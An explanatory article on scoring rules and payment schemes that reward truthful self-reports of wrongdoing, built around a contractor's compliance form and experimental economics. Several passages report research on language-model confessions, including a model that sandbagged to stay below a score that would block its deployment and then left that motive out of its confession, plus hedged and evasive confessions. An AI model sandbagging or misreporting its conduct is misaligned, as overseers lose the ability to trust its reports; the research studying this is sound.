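# Designing payments that make people and AI systems report their own wrongdoing truthfully

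## What a payment for self-reports has to do

Self-reporting means telling an authority, an employer or a researcher about one's own conduct, including conduct that broke a rule. Whoever did the work usually knows more about what went wrong than an inspector who arrives later, and asking costs less than inspecting. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the economic theory of law enforcement. Their examples are firms that report under environmental and safety rules, people who tell the police about an accident they were in, and criminals who confess. They write that people presumably report because they fear worse treatment if they don't.

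In a secondary report, someone who has finished a piece of work says whether they broke the rules while doing it. They are paid for this report separately from the work. The payment for the report has to make the accurate answer the most profitable one, even for a person who does not know whether she broke a rule. Statisticians solved a version of this problem for weather forecasts and other predictions. Economists have worked on other versions in the theory of law enforcement and in mechanism design, the study of rules that give good results even though everyone pursues their own interests.

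### Who asks for such reports

Regulators mostly reward self-reports with smaller punishments. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for firms that disclose their own violations within 21 days of discovering them. The 21 days begin once anyone at the facility has a reasonable basis for believing that a violation "has, or may have, occurred", so the agency wants firms to report doubtful cases too. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice released its first department-wide self-disclosure policy for corporate crime, which covers everything except antitrust. A company that discloses misconduct, cooperates and puts things right can normally expect prosecutors not to charge it.

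Tax authorities want the same from individuals. The US Internal Revenue Service has a Voluntary Disclosure Practice for people who broke tax law deliberately, and the IRS (2025) proposed simpler penalties to encourage more of them to apply. In late October 2026 the agency's chief tax compliance officer called the new version "extremely close" to release, according to El Cronista's *IRS changes the rules*. Under the old version, applicants had to admit wilful conduct before they knew whether the agency would accept them, which a lawyer would probably advise against.

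Researchers also need self-reports about behavior that is not a crime. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a drug trial whose participants must say whether they drank alcohol during the trial. Only the participants ever know whether they did.

The newest self-reporters are language models. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to write a confession after its main answer. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone. The payment is the training reward, a number that training adjusts the model to increase. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes related work by other groups, including Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and Anthropic's research on eliciting honesty.

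### The contractor's form

Suppose a client pays a contractor $5,000 to run ten safety tests on a building. Afterwards he sends her a separate form about rule-breaking. She is sure she ran nine of the tests, but not the seventh. The log has a gap that afternoon, and she half remembers running the test but may be thinking of another site. The client will pay something for the form on top of the $5,000, and he has to decide how much and for what.

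The contractor is the reporter and the client is the payer. Let x = 1 if she skipped a test and x = 0 if she did not. Let p be the probability she assigns to x = 1, say 0.3, and let q be the probability she states on the form. A plain yes is q = 1 and a plain no is q = 0. If she writes that there is a 30% chance she missed test seven, she has made an uncertain admission, with q = 0.3. Her report is truthful if q = p. The client can't ask for q = x, because she doesn't know x.

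Her expected payoff from an answer is the average of the payments it might bring, each weighted by the probability she gives it. If some answer earns $100 when x is 0 and nothing when x is 1, it is worth 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $0 = $70 to her, although nobody will ever hand her $70. In general, if the client pays S(q, x), her expected payoff is

p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

A scheme is incentive compatible if the truthful report gives the reporter the highest expected payoff, whatever the value of p. The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the idea in 1972. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, its account of the 2007 economics prize, Hurwicz treated an institution as a game in which people send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, turns the messages into outcomes. The designer has to accept that people will send whatever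 message serves them best.

The Academy illustrates a rule that fails with the sale of a piano. The seller and buyer each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both named honest prices, they would trade whenever the piano was worth more to the buyer. But the seller gains by naming more than the piano is worth to her, and the buyer gains by naming less, so some sales that would benefit both never happen. The contractor's form is a simpler game, with one player and one message, but the contractor can also gain by reporting falsely.

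Expected payoff is a simplification. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, point out that guarantees about expected scores assume people value each extra unit of score equally. This assumption fails if, for example, the payer gives one prize to the top scorer. The standard model that Lehmann sets out also assumes that the reporter does not care what the payer does with the information. But a contractor cares a lot if the client can use her form to take back the $5,000. Her stake is whatever she could gain or lose from how the client uses her report, apart from the payment for accuracy. We assume for now that she has no stake, so she keeps the $5,000 whatever she writes.

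### Three payments that fail

If the client offers $100 for admitting a violation, the contractor who skipped a test will admit it. The contractor who ran all ten will falsely admit to a violation too, because a denial earns her nothing. The client then can't tell which admissions are true.

He might instead offer $100 for a clean report, and then everybody denies wrongdoing. Employers have long run similar schemes for injuries. OSHA (2018), the US workplace safety agency, describes programmes that give workers a prize or bonus at the end of an injury-free month. Unreported injuries don't count, so a worker with a sprained wrist has a reason to keep quiet about it. OSHA allows these programmes if the employer takes adequate precautions to ensure workers feel free to report, and it warns that a promise of no retaliation may not be enough when a worker who reports would lose a substantial reward.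 Among other precautions, it suggests a separate reward for pointing out unsafe conditions.

On the contractor's form, adding a bonus for admissions to offset the bonus for clean reports achieves nothing, because both depend on the answer to the same question. If a clean report earns $100 and an admission earns $60, everybody still denies wrongdoing to get the extra $40. If the two bonuses are equal, the client is paying a flat fee, which gives the contractor no incentive to answer truthfully.

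A flat fee rewards neither lying nor accuracy, and an accurate report takes work, since the contractor would have to dig out the log and ring the site. Lehmann notes that it is irrational for a reporter to look for the answer if doing so takes any effort or money and the pay is the same regardless. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) describes the same problem in paid surveys and ratings, where some people answer large numbers of questions for the money without trying to get them right. Because a flat fee is the same whatever the contractor says, even the smallest stake can decide the report, and embarrassment alone is enough to make the contractor deny wrongdoing.

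When the reward ignores a language model's reports of failure, training can leave the model admitting more of its failures or fewer. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, took a small model that already admitted many of its failures and trained it on an arithmetic puzzle in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle. They ran the same training 20 times. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.340 and 0.490, while the share of failures admitted ended anywhere from 0.257 to 0.903. Ten runs finished above the starting model's rate of admission and ten below it, roughly as one would expect of a behaviour that the reward ignores. By contrast, when training tied a harmless phrase to an explicit cue in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the cue perfectly at the end.

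The fee in this experiment was not quite flat, because the reward covered the whole output, so a failed attempt also lowered the reward for the words admitting it. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding those words from this penalty raised the rate of admission by 0.19 on average. Larger follow-ups did not show that shielding reliably narrows the spread between runs, so the penalty does not explain the drift.

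All three payments fail because the money depends only on q. If we write the payment as f(q), the expected payoff is p × f(q) + (1 − p) × f(q) = f(q), which doesn't depend on p. The answer that pays best is therefore the same for everyone, whether they are guilty, innocent or unsure.

Paying on the facts alone doesn't encourage truthful reports either. If the client deducts $500 whenever he finds a skipped test, regardless of the contractor's answer on the form, she may test more carefully but has no reason to prefer one answer to another. Adding a separate payment for her answer doesn't help, because she can no longer change the facts and the same answer pays most whether or not she skipped a test. The payment for each answer must depend on the facts, so that admitting pays better, relative to denying, when x is 1 than when x is 0.

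### What the payment can depend on

The client rarely sees x itself, but he can use anything correlated with it. Suppose he sends an inspector who finds fault in 80% of cases where the contractor skipped a test and in 5% of cases where she did not. The unsure contractor expects a bad finding with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275. A contractor who knows she ran every test expects one with probability 0.05, and a contractor who knows she skipped one expects it with probability 0.8. Because they expect different findings, a payment that depends on both the form and the finding can make different answers best for them. If the client used a coin flip instead of an inspection, all three would expect heads with probability 0.5, and their expected payment would again depend only on what they reported.

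People make this mistake in less obvious forms. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of AI agents in economic theory, describes an attempt to design a scheme to reward graders for honest grades. The scheme judged each grader's report against a benchmark that was, by construction, independent of what that grader had observed. With such a benchmark, a grader who always gives the same report does at least as well as an honest one, and the project's internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

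The correlation can come from three places. The payer can check the facts in an audit, which usually costs money, covers only some of the reports and sometimes gets the answer wrong. The reporter can supply evidence, such as the log page with the gap in it, for a judge (a person or a model) to assess. Or the payer can compare her report with other people's answers, perhaps those of an electrician who was on site that week. Zhang and colleagues, among others, call methods based on this idea peer prediction.

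When the payer can learn the truth, Lehmann recommends using it directly, through bets or a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule is a payment based on q and x whose expected value is highest when q equals p. With either method, the reporter's best answer does not depend on what anyone else says. But evidence supports admissions much better than denials. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that it is easier for a judge to verify one specific thing that a model claims to have done wrong than to find everything that might be wrong with an answer.

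### How a report can go wrong

A poor scheme can produce several kinds of bad report, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| Error | What the contractor knows | What she writes |
|---|---|---|
| False denial | She skipped test seven | "I carried out all ten tests." |
| False admission | She carried out all ten | "I skipped test seven." |
| Hedging | She skipped test seven | "There is maybe a 50% chance that I missed one." |
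| Empty report | She skipped test seven | "Nothing to declare." |
| Evasive report | She skipped test seven | "Some of my paperwork was late." |

A contractor who misremembers can also make a false denial or a false admission by honest mistake. An uncertain admission is correct if it matches what she believes, so 30% was the right answer for her even if the log later proves that she ran the test. Hedging means stating more doubt than she has, in order to limit the possible loss. A hedged report looks the same as an honestly uncertain one, because the two differ only in p, her actual belief, which only she knows.

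Language models produce most of these too. Barak and colleagues had a judge model sort confessions by how they dealt with a known piece of bad behaviour. In good confessions, the model admitted the behaviour as a failure to follow an instruction. In others, it mentioned the behaviour only elsewhere, such as in a list of uncertainties, without conceding that it had failed to follow any instruction, which is a mild form of evasion. Sometimes the model left the behaviour out or denied it, and sometimes it claimed to be unsure, which is hedging if it knew better. In a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing poorly, most of the apparent denials turned out to be borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but left out that it had done so to stay under a score that would have blocked its deployment.

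Empty reports are hard for the payer to judge because they are often true. A contractor who ran all ten tests will say she has nothing to declare, and so will one who skipped the seventh. If a contractor admits skipping the seventh test, the client's inspector has to check only that one, but if she declares nothing, he has to check all ten. In the LessWrong discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, one participant points out that when an AI system says its work is fine, or names something mostly harmless as the worst thing it did, verifying the claim is as hard as checking the work itself.

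## Choosing a score that makes the true probability the best report

Assume for now that the client always learns later whether the contractor skipped a test, for example because another firm repeats all ten, and that the contractor cares only about her expected payment. The client needs a payment S(q, x) that makes q = p her best answer. People who grade weather forecasts had the same need. Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that forecast verification had been controversial for more than half a century, in large part because nobody could agree on a scale. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Brier was the first to look for a score that a forecaster couldn't improve by being dishonest. In 1956 John McCarthy clearly stated the general condition that such a score must meet.

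A scoring rule is proper if, for every true probability p, no report q has a higher expected payment than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payment.

The client needs a strictly proper rule, under which the true probability earns more on average than any other report. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because a truthful report earns only as much as any other. The same is true of paying $100 for being on the right side of 50%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls this the zero-one score. A contractor with p = 0.3 expects $70 under it whether she writes 30%, 5% or 0%, so she has no reason to lie but also no reason to tell the client how much doubt she has.

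### The quadratic rule

Brier's solution was to square the error. In dollars, the client can pay

S(q, x) = 100 × (1 − (x − q)²).

If the contractor skipped a test, x = 1 and she gets 100 × (1 − (1 − q)²). If she ran them all, x = 0 and she gets 100 × (1 − q²). She gives the first case probability p and the second 1 − p, so her expected pay is

100 × (1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²).

The two deductions multiply out to p − 2pq + q², which is the same as (p − q)² + p(1 − p). Her expected pay is therefore

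100 × (1 − p(1 − p)) − 100 × (p − q)².

The first part is her expected score if she tells the truth. It doesn't contain q, so her report can't affect it. The second part is the amount she expects to lose by misreporting. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper.

The contractor who thinks there is a 30% chance that she missed test seven has an expected payment of 100 × (1 − 0.21) = $79 if she reports 30%. The table shows her expected payment for other answers, and under a simpler rule that doesn't square the error.

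| Stated probability q | Quadratic pay if she ran every test | Quadratic pay if she skipped one | Expected quadratic pay | Expected linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $0 | $70 | $70 |
| 0.1 | $99 | $19 | $75 | $66 |
| 0.3 | $91 | $51 | $79 | $58 |
| 0.5 | $75 | $75 | $75 | $50 |
| 0.7 | $51 | $91 | $63 | $42 |
| 1 | $0 | $100 | $30 | $30 |

If she believes the probability is 30%, flatly denying it costs her $9 on average and pretending not to know costs $4. A small lie, such as writing 25%, costs only 25 cents.

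### Why an unsquared error fails

The client might prefer to pay 100 × (1 − |x − q|) dollars, which is easier to explain. The contractor gets a dollar for every percentage point she placed on what turned out to be true. With p = 0.3, her expected pay is 70 − 40q dollars, so each percentage point she adds to q lowers it by 40 cents, and she does best by reporting 0. The best report is 0 whenever p is below one half and 1 whenever p is above it, so a contractor who thinks there is a 49% chance that she skipped a test will report 0.

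Gneiting and Raftery list this linear score among those that are intuitively appealing but improper, because a forecaster does best by overstating whatever she thinks most likely. This happens because the possible loss and gain from each extra point of q are the same wherever she starts. Under the quadratic rule, they change with q. Moving from 0 to 1% costs her one cent if she ran every test and gains her $1.99 if she skipped one, so it pays to report even a slight doubt. Moving from 30% to 31% costs her 61 cents if she ran every test and gains her $1.39 if she skipped one. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that she skipped one, that move loses her a little money on average, so she stops at 30%.

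### All proper rules come from convex curves

The quadratic rule is one of infinitely many proper rules. Leonard Savage described them all in *Elicitation of personal probabilities and expectations* (1971), building on McCarthy, and Gneiting and Raftery later stated the result rigorously for any set of outcomes.

On a graph of the contractor's expected pay against her belief p, each report is a straight line, because expected pay is a weighted average of two fixed payments. Under the quadratic rule, the line for q = 0.3 falls from $91 at p = 0, where she is certain that she ran every test, to $51 at p = 1, where she is certain that she skipped one. The line for q = 0 falls from $100 to $0, and the line for q = 0.5 is level at $75. The contractor wants to choose the report whose line is highest at her own p.

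Now draw a curve G that bends upwards, like a bowl (mathematicians call such a curve convex), and for each q use the straight line that touches G at q. A tangent to a bowl lies below the bowl everywhere except where it touches. So for a contractor with belief p, the line that touches at p reaches the curve, and every other line passes underneath. Her best report is p. To read off the two payments, follow the tangent at q to the edges of the graph. If G′(q) is its slope, then

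S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q) × G′(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − q × G′(q).

Waggoner (2017), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Prediction Markets*, also argues the converse, that every proper rule comes from a curve that never bends downwards. For any fixed report, expected pay is a straight line when plotted against the reporter's belief. Let G(p) be the expected pay of a truthful reporter with belief p. Under a proper rule, no other report has higher expected pay at that belief, so G follows the top of these lines and therefore never bends downwards. If G has a straight stretch, the reports along it share a tangent, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

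For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 100 × (1 − p + p²), which is $100 at both edges and $75 in the middle. The vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent at q is

D(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − G′(q) × (p − q).

This gap, called the Bregman divergence, is the expected pay that a reporter gives up by stating q when she believes p. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, use it as the cost of pretending to hold another belief. With the quadratic curve, it is 100 × (p − q)², as before. Savage showed that for yes-or-no questions, the loss must be a multiple of (p − q)² if it is to be the same in both directions, so that stating 10% when one believes 30% loses as much as stating 30% when one believes 10%.

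A client who cares more about some errors than others can choose another curve. Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that a proper rule for a yes-or-no question is equivalent to a set of small bets, one for each threshold t between 0 and 1. If the contractor states more than t and turns out to have run every test, she loses an amount proportional to t. If she states t or less and turns out to have skipped one, she loses an amount proportional to 1 − t. She prefers the first risk to the second exactly when p is greater than t, so stating p minimizes her expected loss at every threshold. The quadratic rule gives all thresholds equal weight. If the client would send a crew to repeat the tests whenever the chance of a skipped one exceeded 10%, he could put most of the weight near 10%, where a misreport would change his decision. The rule stays strictly proper as long as every interval of thresholds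 has some weight.

### Quadratic or logarithmic

The main alternative to the quadratic rule is the logarithmic rule, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952. It pays the logarithm of the probability that the reporter gave to the true answer. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the forecasting site Good Judgement Open scores its users with Brier's quadratic rule, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one.

Suppose the contractor starts from $100 under the logarithmic rule and loses $25 each time the probability she placed on the truth halves. Both this rule and the quadratic rule then pay $100 for a certain and correct answer and $75 for a report of 50%. They differ most when she denies a violation that happened.

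| Stated probability | Quadratic, no violation | Quadratic, violation | Logarithmic, no violation | Logarithmic, violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| 30% | $91 | $51 | $87 | $57 |
| 10% | $99 | $19 | $96 | $17 |
| 1% | $100 | $2 | $100 | −$66 |
| 0.1% | $100 | $0 | $100 | −$149 |
| 0 | $100 | $0 | $100 | unlimited loss |

The argument for the logarithmic rule is that small doubts matter in self-reports. Most contractors ran their tests, and the client would like to hear from the few who have a 5% doubt. Under the quadratic rule, a contractor with that doubt loses an average of 25 cents if she writes a plain "no" and 16 cents if she writes 1%, which is hardly enough to make checking the log worthwhile. Under the logarithmic rule, writing 1% costs her about $1.49 on average, and a plain "no" has an unlimited expected cost because she sees a 5% chance of an unlimited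 penalty.

But nobody can collect an unlimited sum. Once the contractor has no more money to lose, a bolder denial costs her nothing extra, so the real payments no longer follow the logarithm. The logarithmic rule is also harsh on honest people with bad memories. A contractor who is sincerely certain that she ran every test, but is wrong, loses everything. Under the quadratic rule, she gets nothing for the form but keeps the rest of her money.

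The client can limit losses by accepting only answers between 1% and 99%, which makes the worst payment −$66. Everyone whose belief falls inside that range still does best by stating it, and everyone below it writes 1%. For people filling in a form about themselves, the quadratic rule seems the better default, because its payments have a floor and it allows a plain "no". A logarithmic rule with limits is worth the trouble when the payer badly wants to hear about doubts of a few percent and the reporter can bear a loss.

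### What the payer may change

The client can strengthen the incentive by multiplying all the payments by the same positive number. If he pays up to $1,000 instead of $100, the contractor's best answer is still 30%, but a flat denial now costs her $90 in expectation.

He can also add or subtract any amount that depends only on x. The $500 deduction for a skipped test, for example, lowers her expected pay by $150 whatever she writes, so the ranking of the answers doesn't change. Waghmare and Ziegel call two rules equivalent if they differ only in these two ways.

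A sum of proper rules is also proper, so the client could ask for a separate probability for each of the ten tests, score each answer with the quadratic rule and add up the payments. The contractor would then write 0% for the nine tests she remembers and 30% for the seventh.

He can't safely add anything that depends on q. Suppose he prefers clean forms and adds a bonus of $20 × (1 − q), which shrinks as she admits more doubt. Her expected pay now peaks at q = p − 0.1, so she writes 20% when she believes 30%. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that a linear bonus like this shifts everyone's answer but loses no information as long as the answers stay away from the ends of the scale. A client who knows the size of his bonus can add the ten points back, except for people who believe 10% or less, because they all write 0.

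A bonus for a completely clean form does more harm. If he adds a bonus only for q = 0, and sets it at $20, one fifth the size of the accuracy payment, the contractor expects $90 from a flat denial and $79 from the truth. Everyone who puts the probability of their own wrongdoing below about 45% would deny it, because the expected cost of that lie, 100 × p², is less than $20.

The scale has to be the same for both values of x. If the client doubles the payments whenever he finds a violation, a contractor who believes 30% does best by writing 46%, because her answer affects her pay twice as much when he finds one. The same problem arises with meteorologists' skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. That largest improvement, and therefore the scale, depends on the outcome, and Gneiting and Raftery note that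 skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Under a skill score based on Brier's rule, with a single form and a reference forecast of 10%, a contractor who believes 30% would do best to write about 0.5%. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from misreporting under such skill scores becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, but a contractor may fill in only one form.

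### Paying less for an uninformative answer

Under the quadratic rule, a contractor who reports 50% gets $75 whatever the client later discovers. She can do this without opening the log or remembering anything about the job. A contractor who believes the probability is 30% and reports it expects only $4 more, so if she dislikes risk, she may prefer the certain $75. Liu and Saona (2026) show this for the same rule in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*.

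The client can take $75 off every payment, since subtracting a constant doesn't change how the answers rank. The rule becomes 25 − 100 × (x − q)². A report of 50% now earns nothing, and a certain and correct one earns $25. A truthful contractor expects 100 × (p − 0.5)² dollars, which is never negative, so she has no reason to refuse the form if filling it in costs her nothing.

But if the form takes $5 worth of each person's time, everyone with a belief between about 28% and 72% would rather not fill it in, including our contractor, who expects a payment of $4. The client loses the people who are unsure, whose doubts he wanted to learn about. All of them would have taken part under the original rule.

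The lower baseline also means that the contractor may owe money. If she writes 30%, she receives $16 if she ran every test and owes $24 if she skipped one. If the client forgives that debt, the contractor has no reason to report her doubt, because a flat denial would earn her $25 with probability 0.7, or $17.50 on average, while the truth would earn her $11.20 on average.

No formula avoids this problem. Suppose some answer between 0 and 1, say 50%, always earns zero. Under a strictly proper rule, someone who believes the probability is 50% must expect less than zero from every other answer, so every other answer must risk a negative payment. The client therefore has to give up strict properness, zero pay for an uninformative answer, or the guarantee that nobody will owe him money. Since he owes the contractor $5,000 for the job, he could agree with her beforehand to hold back $75 of it and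 deduct any negative payment from that.

The uninformative answer depends on what the client already knows, so it isn't always 50%. If he knows that contractors skip a test on one job in ten, a report of 10% gives him no new information. Under the original rule, someone who knows no more than he does expects $91 from that report and $90 from answering "no". To stop paying for what he already knows, he can subtract the payment that a report of 10% would have earned, which is $99 if there was no violation and $19 if there was. Both amounts depend only on x, so truthful reporting remains her best choice. Waggoner describes the same subtraction in Robin Hanson's design for prediction markets, where each forecaster receives the score of her own forecast minus the score of the previous one. If the previous forecast was 50% and she raises it to 60%, she gains $9 on the scale used here if the event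 happens and loses $11 if it doesn't, so she expects to gain from the change only if she believes the probability is above 55%. Waggoner warns that the scheme relies on asking each person once, because someone who can come back may gain by misleading the others first and correcting the forecast later.

With the baseline at 10%, a contractor who ran every test and says so earns $1, and one who skipped a test and admits it earns $81. That pays her an extra $80 for skipping a test. The client can cancel this by deducting $80 from the $5,000 whenever he finds a skipped test. The deduction applies whether or not she filled in the form, so it gives her no reason to refuse the form.

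None of these subtractions affects the contractor's incentive to check the log. Under the original rule, she expects $79 before checking and $100 after, if the log would settle the matter, so she will check if doing so costs her less than $21. Subtracting $75 from both figures leaves that difference unchanged. Liu and Saona stress that a proper rule makes people report what they know but may not make it worth their while to find out.

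The client could scale up the payments. If he can't pay more than $100 or less than zero, he can use a V-shaped curve with its point at the reporter's belief before she investigates. According to Liu and Saona, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this curve gives the strongest incentive to investigate within such limits. For a starting belief of 30%, any answer below 30% would earn about $43 if there was no violation and nothing if there was, and any answer above 30% would earn $100 if there was a violation and nothing if there wasn't. The contractor expects $30 if she doesn't check the log and $60 if she does, so she will now spend up to $30 on checking. But the client has to know her starting belief in advance, and because the two arms of the V are straight, she has no reason to tell him more than which side of 30% she is on.

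## Paying for uncertain and hedged admissions

The contractor wrote 30% because of a gap in a log and an incomplete memory of one afternoon. A second contractor might write 30% because she doesn't know what the rule means, and a third because she skipped the test and doesn't want to admit it. The client can score all three answers only if he decides beforehand which later fact will count as x = 1.

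### What the doubt is about

When the contractor has forgotten what happened, or hasn't looked, x is a fact about the past, equal to 1 if test seven never took place and 0 if it did. It may be possible to find out which by checking the log or asking a colleague, and the quadratic rule, which subtracts 100 × (x − q)² from a payment of $100, works as before.

Now suppose she remembers test seven perfectly, but she ran it with a borrowed gauge and the contract calls for "calibrated instruments". She could read every record of the test and still not know whether she broke the rule. Here x has to be a ruling, with a value of 1 if a particular engineer, reading the contract as it stood that day, decides that the borrowed gauge broke it. Her p is a forecast of his decision. If she sees a 60% chance that he will rule against her, the truthful answer is 60%, and she can expect only $76 for it, however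 well she remembers the test. The client should name the engineer before reading the forms, so that he can't choose one who will give the ruling he wants.

Doubts about the facts and about the rule can also combine. If she thinks it 50% likely that she used the borrowed gauge, and 60% likely that the engineer would object if she did, her chance of having broken the rule is again 30%. A client who reads "30%" can't tell whether to check the log or ask the engineer. He learns more by asking separately whether she used the gauge and whether using it would break the rule, and scoring the second answer only if she did use it. She then does best by answering 50% and 60%.

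The client can use the same x for pretended doubt as for real doubt. A contractor who knows that she skipped the test but writes 50% gets $75, when the truth would have earned her $100. The client might want to define x as "she knew", but he can't observe that. He can't detect hedging from a single form, but he might from a few hundred, because about half of the people who write 50% should turn out to have broken the rule. If 80% of them did, many were either hedging or badly mistaken about themselves.

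### A form with three boxes

Most people would rather tick a box than state a probability. Suppose the form has boxes for "yes", "no" and "unsure". A correct yes or no earns $100, a wrong one earns nothing, and "unsure" earns c dollars whatever the client later discovers. To someone with belief p, the boxes are worth

yes: 100p  no: 100(1 − p)  unsure: c.

"Unsure" is the best box when c is larger than the expected payment from either of the other boxes, so p must lie between 1 − c/100 and c/100. If c is $50 or less, nobody gains by ticking it. Our contractor expects $70 from "no", so she will tick "unsure" only if it pays more than $70.

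To see how c affects how many people choose the middle box, imagine 100 contractors. Sixty of them each put the chance that they skipped a test at 2%, fifteen at 15%, ten at 30%, five at 50% and ten at 95%, and all of these estimates are correct.

| Pay for "unsure" | Beliefs for which it is the best box | Contractors who tick it | Skipped tests hidden among the "no" forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 40% to 60% | 5 | about 6 in 85 forms |
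| $75 | 25% to 75% | 15 | about 3 in 75 forms |
| $90 | 10% to 90% | 30 | about 1 in 60 forms |
| $99 | 1% to 99% | 100 | nobody ticks "no" |

A higher payment makes a "no" more trustworthy but an "unsure" less informative. At $60, half of the people who tick "unsure" have skipped a test. At $90, about a quarter of them have, and the client has six times as many "unsure" forms to follow up.

The thresholds needn't be symmetrical. Suppose the client wants to hear from everyone who sees more than a 10% chance of a violation, but wants a plain "yes" only from people above 60%. He can pay $100 for a correct "no" and nothing for a wrong one, $90 for "unsure", and $100 for a correct "yes" and $75 for a wrong one. At p = 0.1, "no" is worth 0.9 × $100 = $90, the same as "unsure". At p = 0.6, "yes" is worth 0.6 × $100 + 0.4 × $75 = $90, so people switch from "unsure" to "yes" there. A wrong "no" pays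 $75 less than a wrong "yes", but a contractor who is sure that she ran every test still earns the most by answering "no".

These ranges assume that people compare average payments, but a visibly safe option probably attracts more people than that assumption predicts. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, ran a game in which students chose an action and also guessed what their partner would choose. In one version, with 28 students, they added a "safe guess" that paid the same whatever the partner did. Many students took it, although they could have removed the risk more profitably by combining the other options. The researchers suggest that people stop searching once they find an easy way to avoid risk. A client who adds an "unsure" box should therefore set c somewhat lower than the calculated value.

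### Why cautious people drift towards 50%

Even when a form asks for a number and has no middle box, cautious people can hedge by writing a number closer to 50% than they believe. Suppose the contractor thinks there is a 30% chance that she skipped a test. Under the quadratic rule, if she truthfully writes 30%, she gets $91 if she ran every test and $51 if she skipped one. If she writes 40%, the payments are $84 and $64. Her average payment falls by only $1, while the gap between the two payments shrinks from $40 to $20, so she may prefer to write 40% if she dislikes risk.

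How far she goes depends on what an extra dollar is worth to her in each case. If u is her utility and u′ the value of one more dollar, her best answer satisfies

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S(q, 1))/u′(S(q, 0)).

When p is below 50%, a contractor ends up poorer if she skipped a test than if she didn't, so an extra dollar matters more to her if she skipped one. This makes the last fraction greater than 1, which pushes q above p. When p is above 50%, the same reasoning pushes q below p. For example, suppose she would swap a 50% chance of $100 for $34 in cash, and her taste for risk doesn't change with her wealth. If she believes there is a 30% chance that she skipped a test, she will report about 38%.

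Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, proved that if a proper rule pays the same for an answer of 50% whatever the truth turns out to be, every risk-averse person shades their answer towards 50%, and more risk-averse people shade further. They also proved that any one person still gives a higher answer when their belief is higher. The client therefore gets distorted numbers, but they are in the right order if the contractors are about equally cautious.

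They tested the theory on 301 people, mostly students, in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Each person judged 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with true probabilities between 3% and 90%, by choosing from a table of payments that followed the quadratic rule. The highest payment was 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. As expected, people gave answers that were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. A second group played for ten times as much, with a top payment slightly above a graduate's starting monthly salary, and its answers were even closer to 50%. A third group received a flat fee and only imagined the payments, and its answers were less biased but noisier. So a client who raises his payments to make lying more expensive may get less accurate answers.

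Caution about money can't be the whole explanation. Armantier and Treich made the odds of some events harder to work out, for example by describing them as the sum of the two dice. The true probabilities were the same, but the answers were closer to 50%. People seem to treat a probability as less certain when they struggle to calculate it. The contractor isn't given any odds for test seven, so the same effect may apply there.

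### Paying in chances of a prize

In 2013, the economists Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui proposed a remedy called the binarized scoring rule. The client fixes one prize, say $100, and the contractor's answer determines her chance of winning it. That chance is 1 − (x − q)², where q is the probability she reports of having skipped a test, and x is 1 if she skipped one and 0 if she didn't. If she believes the probability is 30% and reports 30%, she has a 91% chance of winning if she ran every test and a 51% chance if she didn't, or 79% overall. If she reports 50% instead, her chance is 75%. She ends up with either $100 or nothing, so a cautious person has no middling payment to prefer. Anyone who would rather have $100 than nothing does best by reporting what she believes, because that gives her the highest chance of winning.

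The argument assumes that the contractor combines the two chances correctly, and people often don't. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, then had them state that probability for a chance at $8. Since the researchers had given the students the right answer, they could see who departed from it.

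One group of students learned that honest answers maximized their chance of winning and saw the exact chances attached to each answer. Many of them gave false answers, mostly nearer to 50%. A second group, which never saw the figures, gave far fewer false answers and showed no drift towards 50%. A third group saw the figures only gradually, through feedback after each round. It started out as truthful as the second group and ended up as inaccurate as the first. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), an earlier report on the experiments, put the rate of false answers above 40% when people had full information and found that only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

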